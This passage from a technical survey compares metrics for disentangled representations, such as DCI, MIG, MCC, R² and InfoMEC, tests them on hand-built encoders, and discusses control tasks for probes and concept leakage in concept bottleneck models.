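4. Repeat this to get 10,000 training examples, fit a linear classifier, and measure its accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

The FactorVAE score keeps the guessing game but simplifies the evidence. The evaluator draws a single batch of 64 images with one factor fixed. For each code, the evaluator divides its variance in the batch by its variance in the whole dataset, and records only the code with the smallest ratio:

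i* = argminᵢ Var(cᵢ in the batch) / Var(cᵢ in all the data).

A majority vote over many batches then assigns each code to a factor. If code 4 usually varied least when size was fixed, the rule predicts "size" whenever code 4 varies least. The score is this rule's accuracy on new batches. Before these steps, Locatello and colleagues excluded codes whose variance over the whole dataset was below 0.05.

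Both scores are accuracies, so blind guessing earns about 1/K. With five factors, 0.2 is the bottom of the scale.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how far a code moves when the evaluator changes the factors it should ignore. Consider a code for size, and position as the factor that should not affect it. Let c(a) be the code's average value when size is set to a, and c(a, b) its value when position is also set to b. The evaluator finds the position that moves the code furthest, averages over sizes, and compares the result with the largest movement possible when size is free to vary:

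IRS = 1 − averageₐ [max_b |c(a, b) − c(a)|] / largest movement.

IRS therefore measures the worst case. A size code that is stable for 31 positions but jumps at the 32nd is penalized as much as one that is unstable everywhere.

### Ease of use: DCI-ES and InfoMEC

None of these scores fully captures how much work a later user must do to extract a factor from the codes. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with three representations: the true factors with some noise, a linear mixture of the factors, and the raw pixels. A linear probe recovers the factors well from the noisy version but can never remove the noise. It recovers them perfectly from the mixture, even though the mixture has the lowest possible disentanglement. A simple probe does badly on the raw pixels, while a powerful one does very well.

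Their extension, DCI-ES, adds a score for explicitness (E), or ease of use. For each factor, the evaluator trains probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots test loss against capacity. The area A lies between this curve and the lowest loss that the representation reaches. Then

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the loss of a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the average, and ℓ* is the best possible loss. The denominator is the area of a triangle, so E is 0 when the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best value.

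For example, let the capacities be 1, 2 and 3, with ℓ_b = 1 and ℓ* = 0. If the losses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the area is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the triangle's area is 1, and E = 0.5. If the simplest probe reaches the lowest loss, E = 1.

Explicitness measures how easily a probe can extract the available information, not how much there is. In experiments on MPI3D, about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven labelled factors, the noisy factors scored 0.99 for explicitness but 0.89 for informativeness, because even the simplest probe extracted nearly all the available information. Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. The linear mixture scored 1.0 with neural-network probes, which start from a linear model, but 0.72 with random forests, which handle mixtures poorly.

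A representation's size also affects its score. With neural-network probes, raw pixels scored 0.82, higher than a VAE's ten codes at 0.71, because a larger input gives even a linear probe more parameters. DCI-ES therefore includes a size score, S = K/L, where K is the number of factors and L is the number of codes.

Eastwood and colleagues found that explicitness predicted performance on 14 further tasks across 30 representations, with a correlation of 0.96 for neural probes and 0.88 for forests. With neural probes, disentanglement and completeness were much weaker predictors. But every task was a linear combination of the factors or a threshold on one of them, and the researchers solved the tasks with low-capacity probes. Explicitness measures how easily such probes can recover the factors, so it should predict success on these tasks, and the result provides little evidence about other kinds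 of tasks.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfoMEC, which redefines the three parts of DCI using information theory. Each entry in its table is the normalised mutual information between a code and a factor, I(cᵢ; zₖ)/H(zₖ), which is the share of the factor's uncertainty that the code removes. For continuous codes, Hsu and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring examples instead of using bins, because binned results depend heavily on the choice of bins.

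To measure modularity, they divide the largest entry in each row by the row's sum and average over the active codes. If r is this average,

InfoM = (r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The subtraction is necessary because a code that carries all K factors equally has a ratio of 1/K. InfoC, which measures compactness, applies the same calculation to columns, with the number of active codes in place of K. In the worked table of importances, the row ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 1, which give an InfoM-style score of 0.80. The column ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, which give an InfoC-style score of 0.55.

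The ratio uses every entry, unlike a gap. With ten active codes, a factor copied equally into two of them scores (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and one copied equally into five scores 0.11, while MIG is zero in both cases.

The third part, InfoE, measures explicitness as the share of a factor's uncertainty that a linear model on all the codes can remove. For continuous factors this is R², although Hsu and colleagues calculate it on the same examples they use to fit the model. The E in DCI-ES also stands for explicitness but measures something different, and it can stay near 1 even when noise lowers InfoE.

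### Which changes leave a score perfect

A score is suitable for testing an identifiability claim only if it tolerates the same changes as the claim does. Take size and position as independent standard Gaussians again. With unlimited data, three pairs of codes would get these scores:

| Codes | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | R² (linear probe) | DCI disentanglement (tree probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
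| −2 × position and 0.5 × size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| position³ and size³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| size + position and size − position | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs contain complete information about both factors, but the second pair's Pearson MCC drops by about a quarter and its linear R² by 40%. The third pair gets a perfect R² and the worst possible disentanglement score. R² is therefore the score to report when claiming to have recovered the factors up to linear mixing, but it is not reliable evidence of one code per factor.

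Eastwood and colleagues prove what different combinations of DCI scores imply when there are as many codes as factors. If D = C = I = 1 and the probe is linear, with importances taken from the size of its weights, the codes match the factors up to order and sign once all are scaled to the same variance. With a nonlinear probe that is invertible and differentiable, they match up to an invertible function of each factor, provided that an importance of zero always means the probe ignores the code. Some importance measures violate this condition, because the importance of a code that helps on some examples and hurts on others can average out to zero. If only I and E equal 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the codes may still be any invertible linear mixture of the factors.

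The next table lists the scores by the question they help answer. The third column gives the changes that can be made to otherwise perfect codes without lowering the score.

| Question | Score | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Does each code carry only one factor? | DCI disentanglement, InfoM, modularity | Reordering and any invertible function of each factor (for DCI, only with a nonlinear probe) |
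| Does each factor sit in one code? | DCI completeness, InfoC, MIG | The same |
| Is one code the best linear predictor of each factor by a wide margin? | SAP | Reordering and rescaling |
| Do codes and factors pair off one to one? | MCC | Reordering and rescaling; with Spearman, also any rising or falling function |
| Can a linear readout recover the factors from all the codes? | R², InfoE | Any invertible linear mixture |
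| How much can the best probe recover? | DCI informativeness | Anything the probe can undo |
| How powerful must the probe be? | DCI-ES explicitness | Any invertible linear mixture, if the simplest probe is linear |
| Which codes stay still when one factor is fixed? | BetaVAE, FactorVAE | No formal class |
| Do codes stay still when other factors change? | IRS | No formal class |

A perfect score in one row does not guarantee the others. An encoder with a single code that follows only size has perfect DCI disentanglement even if it loses position, so disentanglement should be reported with informativeness. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives a similar example for rectangles of varying length and width. Four codes that hold the length, its square, the width and its cube each depend on one factor, but each factor is spread over two codes. Compressing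 every rectangle into one number can capture each factor in a single code, but that code then depends on both factors.

### How far the metrics agree

Since the metrics measure different properties, they could rank the same models differently. Locatello and colleagues checked this between 2018 and 2020 on the VAEs they had trained. On dSprites and two of its variants, most metrics ranked the models similarly, except modularity and, to some extent, IRS. On the other datasets, agreement was mild. The pairs that agreed most closely were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

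The second pair is surprising because MIG measures completeness. The researchers recombined the two steps and found that part of the agreement came from how the metrics filled in their tables. When all reductions used the same table, MIG and SAP agreed strongly with DCI completeness and less with DCI disentanglement. The same reduction also often ranked models differently depending on whether the table entries came from mutual information, decision trees or single-code classifiers. The researchers recommended the DCI reduction with either tree importances or mutual information, and ideally with both.

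Metrics that agree on average can still rank particular models in opposite orders. Two models trained on 3dshapes looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one code at a time and viewed the resulting images. The first model had the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement, 0.94 to 0.77.

In another experiment, they picked the training settings with the best score on one metric and compared them with randomly chosen settings, using a new random seed. On the same dataset and metric, the picked settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials. The figure fell to 62.1% when they used a different metric for the comparison.

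Metrics also disagree in later, smaller comparisons. Hsu and colleagues found rank correlations between InfoMEC and DCI of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The two compactness measures gave opposite results in one of their main comparisons. A VAE that penalises dependence between codes beat their own model by 0.59 to 0.50 on InfoC, averaged over four datasets, but lost by 0.27 to 0.47 on DCI completeness.

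Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, scored 45 representations of 3dshapes learned with two methods. DCI did not correlate with most other metrics, and MIG correlated negatively with nearly all of them. They suspect that DCI needed more tuning. The sample is narrow and they were promoting their own metric, but the result suggests that the earlier agreement depended on the models and settings used.

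Recent papers report few of the metrics used in these studies. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning, which looks for factors with cause-and-effect relations, and on nonlinear independent component analysis, which recovers independent factors from nonlinear mixtures. Of the 62 papers, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. None used MIG, and several used no standard metric. MCC was much more common in the work on independent components (61% of papers) than in the causal work (29%). The survey did not cover concept bottleneck models or SAEs.

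MCC is the most common choice in this literature, at 40%. Locatello and colleagues did not include it among the seven metrics they compared, so their findings on agreement do not cover it.

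## Testing the metric before trusting its score

When two metrics disagree about a trained network, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows how well the network separated the factors. Evaluators can avoid this problem by replacing the network with a formula that turns the true factors into codes, such as code 1 = size + position, and scoring those codes. They then know exactly how the codes relate to the factors, so a wrong score must come from the metric. A high score for a bad representation is a false positive, and a low score for a good one is a false negative.

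### The first counterexamples

Sepliarskaia and colleagues applied this method to five metrics in 2019. They required each metric to give a high score to every representation that has the property the metric targets, and a low score to every representation that lacks that property. They found counterexamples for BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI and SAP.

One test of the FactorVAE metric used three independent Gaussian factors and made every code a blend of all three, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The codes still scored a perfect 1, because the metric only records which code loses the largest share of its variance when one factor is fixed. Fixing the third factor removes 53% of the third code's variance and 38% of the variance of each other code, so the third code is always matched to the third factor, although almost half of its variance comes from the other two.

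SAP, by contrast, scored a good representation too low. When each code was the fifteenth power of one factor, the codes determined the factors exactly, but SAP was only 0.32 because it relies on linear regression.

The case against DCI is more debatable. With 11 factors, a code that has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the others gets a disentanglement score of 0.60, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider too low. If the remaining 20% were all on one other factor, the score would be 0.79. DCI thus penalises many small impurities more than a single large one of the same total, and some users may want the opposite.

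Only MIG passed both tests, but the argument for it relies on exact mutual information, which evaluators have to estimate in practice. Joshi and colleagues later found that MIG stayed below 1 even when the codes were just rescaled copies of independent factors. A likely cause is that sorting continuous values into bins loses information.

A counterexample shows that a metric can fail, but not how quickly it goes wrong as a representation gets worse. In one experiment in *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues therefore started with eight codes that matched eight factors perfectly and gradually replaced them with noise, using 20,000 samples and 100 random seeds. Most metrics fell to about 0 for pure noise, but DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed above 0.3 when the probe was Lasso. Lasso had found nothing useful, but a few tiny weights remained by chance, and these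 two scores depend only on how unevenly the weights are distributed.

Their other experiments exposed different weaknesses:

- When each code was an equal mixture of two factors, BetaVAE still gave a perfect score.
- When four codes each held a copy of the same factor, DCI completeness was a perfect 1.0 with Lasso, which ignores redundant copies, and 0.4 with a random forest.
- When the evaluators had labels for only some of the eight factors, the modularity score and IRS fell, although the representation had not changed.

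Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that DCI with a carefully tuned random forest was the best metric overall. Scores depend heavily on the choice of metric. With the constructed encoders in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), the same rotated factors scored 0.96 on BetaVAE, 0.40 on DCI disentanglement and 0.17 on MIG.

### Four properties that no metric fully satisfies

Joshi and colleagues extended the approach to MCC and R², the scores that recent papers use most. They varied the relationships between factors separately from the encoder's behavior. The factors could be independent, correlated, or linked by exact laws, as in the circuit with a resistor. The encoder could copy the factors, transform them nonlinearly, mix them, drop some, spread them over extra codes, or output noise. The default was five factors, 1,000 samples and five seeds, but some experiments had ten or twenty factors.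 Metrics with a trained probe used 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing.

They wanted a metric to have four properties:

1. The score depends on the encoder alone, however strongly the factors are correlated.
2. The score is 1 if the codes recover every independently varying factor, and lower if they miss one.
3. Extra codes do not change the score if the encoder recovers the same factors equally well.
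4. Codes unrelated to the factors score about 0, whatever the number of codes and samples.

The table gives their verdicts. T-MEX is a 2025 metric based on tests of conditional independence.

| Metric | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra codes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson or Spearman) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
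| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly |

Although MCC fails in every column, Joshi and colleagues consider it reliable, along with R² and DCI, when the factors are independent, there are as many codes as factors, and there are enough samples. The experiments did not include categorical factors or encoders with random outputs, and they did not measure how often trained networks run into these problems.

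### Correlated factors

Let two factors z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let an encoder mix them:

c₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and c₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1.

The covariance between c₁ and z₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of c₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The second pair gives the same values, so

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.9, each code is an almost equal mixture of the two factors. For this same encoder, MCC rises from 0.74 when the factors are independent to 0.88 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the formula approaches (1 + ε)/(1 + ε) = 1. If large shapes are nearly always on the right, for example, the sum of size and position correlates strongly with each. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed encoders.

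In the same example, negative correlation lowers MCC to 0.44 at ρ = −0.9, but MCC then climbs back towards 1 as ρ approaches −1. An evaluator therefore can't correct for correlation by subtracting a fixed amount.

R² passes this test because any invertible linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect score, however correlated the factors are. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend it for correlated factors. Their advice is sound for showing that a linear probe can recover the factors, but not for showing that each factor has its own code.

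DCI disentanglement separates the two encoders, but it fell to almost zero for the mixed ones. The probe needs many codes to undo the mixture for each factor, so the importances spread across the whole table. Each row becomes nearly even, and an even row scores 0. Joshi and colleagues object that evaluators then cannot tell a complete but mixed representation from a useless one.

That near-zero score is correct if the claim is that each code represents one factor, but it is a false negative if the claim allows linear mixing. Joshi and colleagues built these encoders from a random rotation, a stretch and another random rotation, and varied only the stretch. The rotations alone mix every factor into every code, although Joshi and colleagues describe the mixing as moderate. When Carbonneau and colleagues increased mixing step by step, most prediction-based scores fell gradually. DCI probably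 falls to near zero here because the mixing is thorough, and slight mixing may not have the same effect.

Earlier work on trained networks had shown that correlation can hide a problem. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 VAEs on variants of standard datasets in which they had correlated one pair of factors. In one variant of 3dshapes, object size and viewing angle rose together. The networks typically used one code for the joint change and another for deviations from it, so both codes mixed size and angle.

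When two factors are correlated in the training data, the training objective encourages a VAE to entangle them. A VAE draws its codes independently when it generates images. With one code for size and one for angle, it would also generate small objects at large angles, which the training data almost never contain. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model with independently drawn codes can match correlated data perfectly only if its codes are entangled.

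To find the affected pair, they drew a link between each factor and code, weighted by the code's importance for predicting the factor. They then removed links below a rising threshold and recorded when the two factors stopped sharing a connected group of codes. With the strongest correlation, this threshold was 0.38 for size and angle, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without correlation, both values were 0.08. The gaps were smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and on photographs of a robotic arm (0.20 against 0.16).

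Standard metrics calculated over all factors did not reveal the problem. Suppose four of six factors each have their own code, and the other two codes each encode the remaining two factors equally. Each shared code has a DCI disentanglement of 1 − log₆ 2 ≈ 0.61. If all codes have equal weight, the average is (4 + 2 × 0.61)/6 ≈ 0.87, which looks good even though two of the factors are completely mixed.

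Träuble and colleagues used just 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed codes, which improved the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17.

### Missing factors

Suppose an encoder copies some of ten independent factors perfectly and drops the rest. MCC, as Joshi and colleagues calculate it, stays at 1 even if only one factor is left, because it averages over matched pairs and a dropped factor has no pair. Dividing the sum of the correlations by all ten factors would give 0.1 in that case. R², by contrast, falls to roughly the share of factors the encoder keeps.

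The paper contradicts itself about DCI disentanglement. Its overview reports a perfect score even when the encoder loses nine of ten factors, and a proof in the appendix supports this for unlimited data. But in the simulations, the score fell steadily as the encoder dropped factors.

Whether the probe's importances are scaled could explain both results. No code helps to predict a dropped factor, so in the proof, which uses unscaled importances, all the importances for that factor are zero and don't affect the average. In a finite sample, a flexible probe fits some noise and gives the codes small importances. If the software scales these to add up to 1 for each factor, the noise counts as much as a real relationship. The next table shows the resulting scores if the noise spreads evenly over the remaining codes.

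| Factors kept out of ten | MCC | R² | DCI, no importance for dropped factors | DCI, importances scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

This is another reason to report informativeness for each factor alongside DCI disentanglement.

An encoder loses no information by dropping a factor that another factor determines. When one factor was the cube of another and the encoder dropped the cube, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1, because a nonlinear probe could calculate it. Joshi and colleagues rate these metrics as only partly successful because the same probes failed to detect redundancy involving several factors jointly. An exact relationship between factors can also lower DCI when the encoder drops nothing. If the codes include both a factor and its cube, the probe can predict each factor from either code, so the importances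 spread across both codes and the score drops below 1.

### More codes than factors

Large networks and SAEs usually have many more codes than the evaluator has factors. Joshi and colleagues tested metrics under this condition, using five factors and up to ten times as many codes. The three main metrics worked when the codes were plain copies of the factors, but each failed on some other kind of encoder.

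MCC was too low when several codes together encoded one factor. For example, an angle is determined by its sine and cosine together, but not by either alone. MCC matches each factor to only one code, so it was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and about 0.65 with ten. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1, since each code still depended on a single factor.

DCI failed when every code was a linear mixture of all the factors. Its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the codes were just as mixed. Chance alignment probably explains the increase. Out of 50 random mixtures of five independent factors, the one closest to a given factor typically correlates with it at about 0.9. A probe can rely on these codes and ignore the others, so the importances look concentrated, as they would if the codes were disentangled.

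R² failed when the encoder had one nonlinear code for each factor and extra codes that combined several factors. The overview describes R² as robust to extra codes, but this experiment supports the failing mark in the paper's table.

### What noise scores by chance

An evaluator can find out what score chance alone gives by using a null encoder, whose codes are random numbers unrelated to the factors. The true correlations are zero, but in a sample of n examples the measured ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For each factor, MCC can choose among m codes. The largest of m such correlations is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero, so

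chance MCC ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

When there are many more codes than factors, the number of factors does not affect the bias in the average score. Each factor's best-match score is too high by about the same amount, so averaging the scores doesn't remove the bias.

With 64 codes and n samples, the chance level is √(2 ln 64 / n), which is about 0.13 for 500 samples and 0.41 for 50. An MCC of 0.45 would therefore be clear evidence of a relationship with 500 samples, but almost no evidence with 50.

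Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. Their own formula does not depend on this ratio, however, because the number of codes enters only through its logarithm:

| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Chance MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 50 | 1.28 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10.2 | 0.20 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same chance level, although their ratios differ by a factor of 100. The rule is a reasonable warning for about ten codes but too strict for thousands.

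The paper reports an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise at m/n = 0.5. The appendix lists a formula value of 0.48 for this case, which implies ten codes and 20 samples. With 64 codes and the same ratio, the sample size would be 128 and the chance level about 0.25. The score of 0.83 therefore reflects a tiny sample and is of little use for judging other evaluations with the same ratio.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.48 and 0.83 to the formula's inaccuracy for few codes and to the larger chance correlations in small samples, but these cannot fully explain it. With 20 samples, unrelated quantities reach a correlation of 0.68 only about once in 1,000 pairs, so an average of 0.83 over ten factors is practically impossible. Four samples would give an average close to 0.83. Four is 20% of 20, so the code may have calculated MCC only on the data held out for testing.

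R² for noise stayed near 0 at every sample size tested, because it was measured on examples that the probe had not seen. DCI disentanglement for noise was near 0 with many samples and moderately too high with few. Carbonneau and colleagues got a less favourable result, a score above 0.3 from noise with 20,000 samples, so the probe's settings evidently matter. A null encoder is a fair comparison only if the evaluator uses the same probe and settings for it as for the real codes.

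### Control tasks for probes

Testing a metric on a null encoder cannot catch every false positive. A representation may contain plenty of information without organising it by the concept being tested, and a strong probe can then learn the concept on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They used ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in its context. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have tag 7 and "run" tag 31. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

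| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one on the real tags, but it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

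Selectivity can also distinguish representations on which probes are about equally accurate. A linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on recognising individual words, most of which have one usual tag. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that training taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

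*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks mostly reward memorisation because they give each word a fixed random tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe, but another test ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe's own ability, since the representation also contributes by making words easy to identify.

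*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule does worse on this measure even if its final accuracy is high. The paper reports that these probes, unlike accuracy probes, don't need tuning to be informative.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That is too strong, because a selective probe may still rely on something that is only correlated with the property. The survey also describes the control as random labels for inputs, without requiring repeated inputs to keep the same label. If every example has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels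 of new examples, so the control measures only chance accuracy.

In a useful control, a probe can succeed only by using the shortcut that the evaluator suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such controls to probes that predict whether inserting a state from a language model's chain of reasoning into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label and measures how well a probe can do using position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so position cannot explain everything they detected. The average margin in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed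 one, was about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same idea would work for CUB, where the voted labels depend only on the species. An evaluator could invent an attribute by giving each species a random yes or no, then train a probe to predict it for new photographs. If the probe does as well on the invented attribute as on "black wings", its accuracy on black wings may come entirely from recognising species.

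### Checks to run before reporting a score

1. Score a null encoder with the same number of codes, samples and factors, and the same probe settings. Also shuffle the real codes between examples, which preserves the relations among codes but breaks their link to the factors. For probes, add a control task that copies the most likely shortcut.
2. Check the sample size by repeating the calculation on half the data. In the simulations by Joshi and colleagues, MCC usually settled by 100 samples, while DCI, and R² with nonlinear codes, needed about 500. More codes or rarer labels can require more.
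3. Measure how the factors depend on each other. If they are correlated, mix the true factors on purpose and score the mixture on the same data. A trained encoder that does no better than this mixture has not shown that it separates the factors. Examine the most strongly correlated pairs individually.
4. Compare the number of codes with the number of factors. If there are fewer codes, report how well each factor can be predicted, and say whether MCC counts unmatched factors as zero. If there are more, also score a random linear mixture of the factors with the same number of codes.
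5. Use several metrics that answer different questions, such as R² for what a linear probe can recover and DCI disentanglement for whether each code carries one factor. Give the results for each factor as well as the average.
6. Repeat the metric on the same representation with different seeds and data splits, then retrain the encoder with different seeds. Report the two spreads separately, because one measures the instability of the metric and the other the instability of the learning method.

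## Measuring leakage between labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model can predict every labelled concept accurately and still pass other information to the part that predicts the task label. The concept label "hooked beak" is either yes or no, but the model usually represents it as a number such as 0.93. Concept accuracy depends only on whether this number is above 0.5. Its exact value can also vary with other things, such as the bird's other features or its species.

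In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They chose the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both labels were now always "no", so they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They trained one network to predict the two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true labels would have allowed only 50%. The output for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, which varies between digits, so it carries some information about which digit is shown.

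*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes three ways to train these models. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor, as in the digit experiment. In joint training, both predictors learn together, so training on the task can change the concept outputs.

Joint training makes leakage more likely. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays through one concept at a time, for ten concepts. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A predictor that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the joint models must have used information beyond the concept. Independently trained models had errors similar to that predictor's.

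### The purity matrix and the Oracle Impurity Score

To measure leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues test how well a probe can predict the other concepts from each concept's representation. They score the probe by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that it ranks an example with the concept above one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 however rare the concept is, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

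The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) uses the true labels as the baseline for correlated concepts:

1. Split the labelled test examples into 80% for training probes and 20% for testing them.
2. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the true label of j from the representation of i alone. Its AUC is entry (i, j) of the purity matrix.
3. Do the same with the true label of i in place of its representation. This gives the oracle matrix.
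4. Subtract the oracle matrix from the purity matrix, square the k × k differences, add them up, take the square root and multiply by 2/k.

No entry can differ by more than 0.5, so the last step keeps the score between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose two concepts are each present in half the examples and their labels agree on 62% of them. Each label then predicts the other with an AUC of 0.62.

| Input to the probe | AUC for concept 1 | AUC for concept 2 |
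|---|---|---|
| Learned representation of concept 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Learned representation of concept 2 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| True label of concept 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| True label of concept 2 | 0.62 | 1 |

The differences are −0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and −0.03, so

OIS = (2/2) × √(0.0004 + 0.0324 + 0.0064 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.20.

Most of this comes from the representation of concept 1, which predicts concept 2 far better than the true label of concept 1 does.

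The OIS squares the differences from the oracle, so it also rises when a representation contains too little information. With k independent concepts, random numbers leak nothing but still score 1/√k, because they reduce every diagonal entry from 1 to 0.5. The score is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.09 for 112. When there are many concepts, a serious leak in a single pair can also have little effect on the score. If one entry exceeds the oracle by 0.4 and the rest match, the OIS is 0.16 with five concepts but 0.007 with 112. Evaluators should therefore publish the signed differences along with the score.

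### The Niche Impurity Score

Several representations can reveal a concept together even if none of them does so alone. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) looks for this kind of leakage:

1. Train one classifier to predict all the concepts from all the representations.
2. For each concept, find the representations whose absolute correlation with its label is above a threshold β. These form the concept's niche.
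3. Hide the niche from the classifier and measure the AUC for that concept using only the remaining representations.
4. Average over the concepts, repeat for β = 0, 0.05, …, 1, and average over the thresholds.

A score near 0.5 means the representations outside a concept's niche contain almost no information about that concept, and a score near 1 means information about each concept is spread widely. Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract a baseline computed from the true labels, so correlated concepts can raise it even if every representation matches its label exactly.

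### Information hidden in the decimals

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on representations they built by hand. They generated 3,000 examples with five yes-or-no concepts. The sign of a Gaussian variable determined each concept, and every pair of these variables had a correlation of 0.25. In the pure version, the number for each concept was random, between 0 and 0.05 if the concept was absent and between 0.95 and 1 if it was present.

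In the impure version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 equal intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts. A value of 0.004 lies in the second interval, which means this concept is absent and only the last of the other four is present. Each number therefore reveals all five concepts.

| Score | Pure version | Impure version |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
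| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

MIG did not detect the leak because the researchers estimated mutual information using a histogram with 20 bins. Each bin was 0.05 wide, the same width as the range with the hidden information, so all 16 intervals fell into one bin. With exact mutual information, MIG would be 0, because every number fully determines every concept.

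DCI has a more basic problem. Its probe receives all five numbers at once and can predict each concept perfectly from that concept's own number, so the hidden copies get almost no importance. SAP uses linear predictions from single numbers, which cannot pick out narrow intervals.

The OIS detected the leak but greatly understated it. With a correlation of 0.25, two labels agree on about 58% of examples, so the oracle AUC is about 0.58. A perfect probe would reach an AUC of 1 for every pair, giving an OIS of about 75%. The measured 22.6% corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.71, probably because a small network has trouble separating intervals only 0.003 wide.

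### What makes trained models impure

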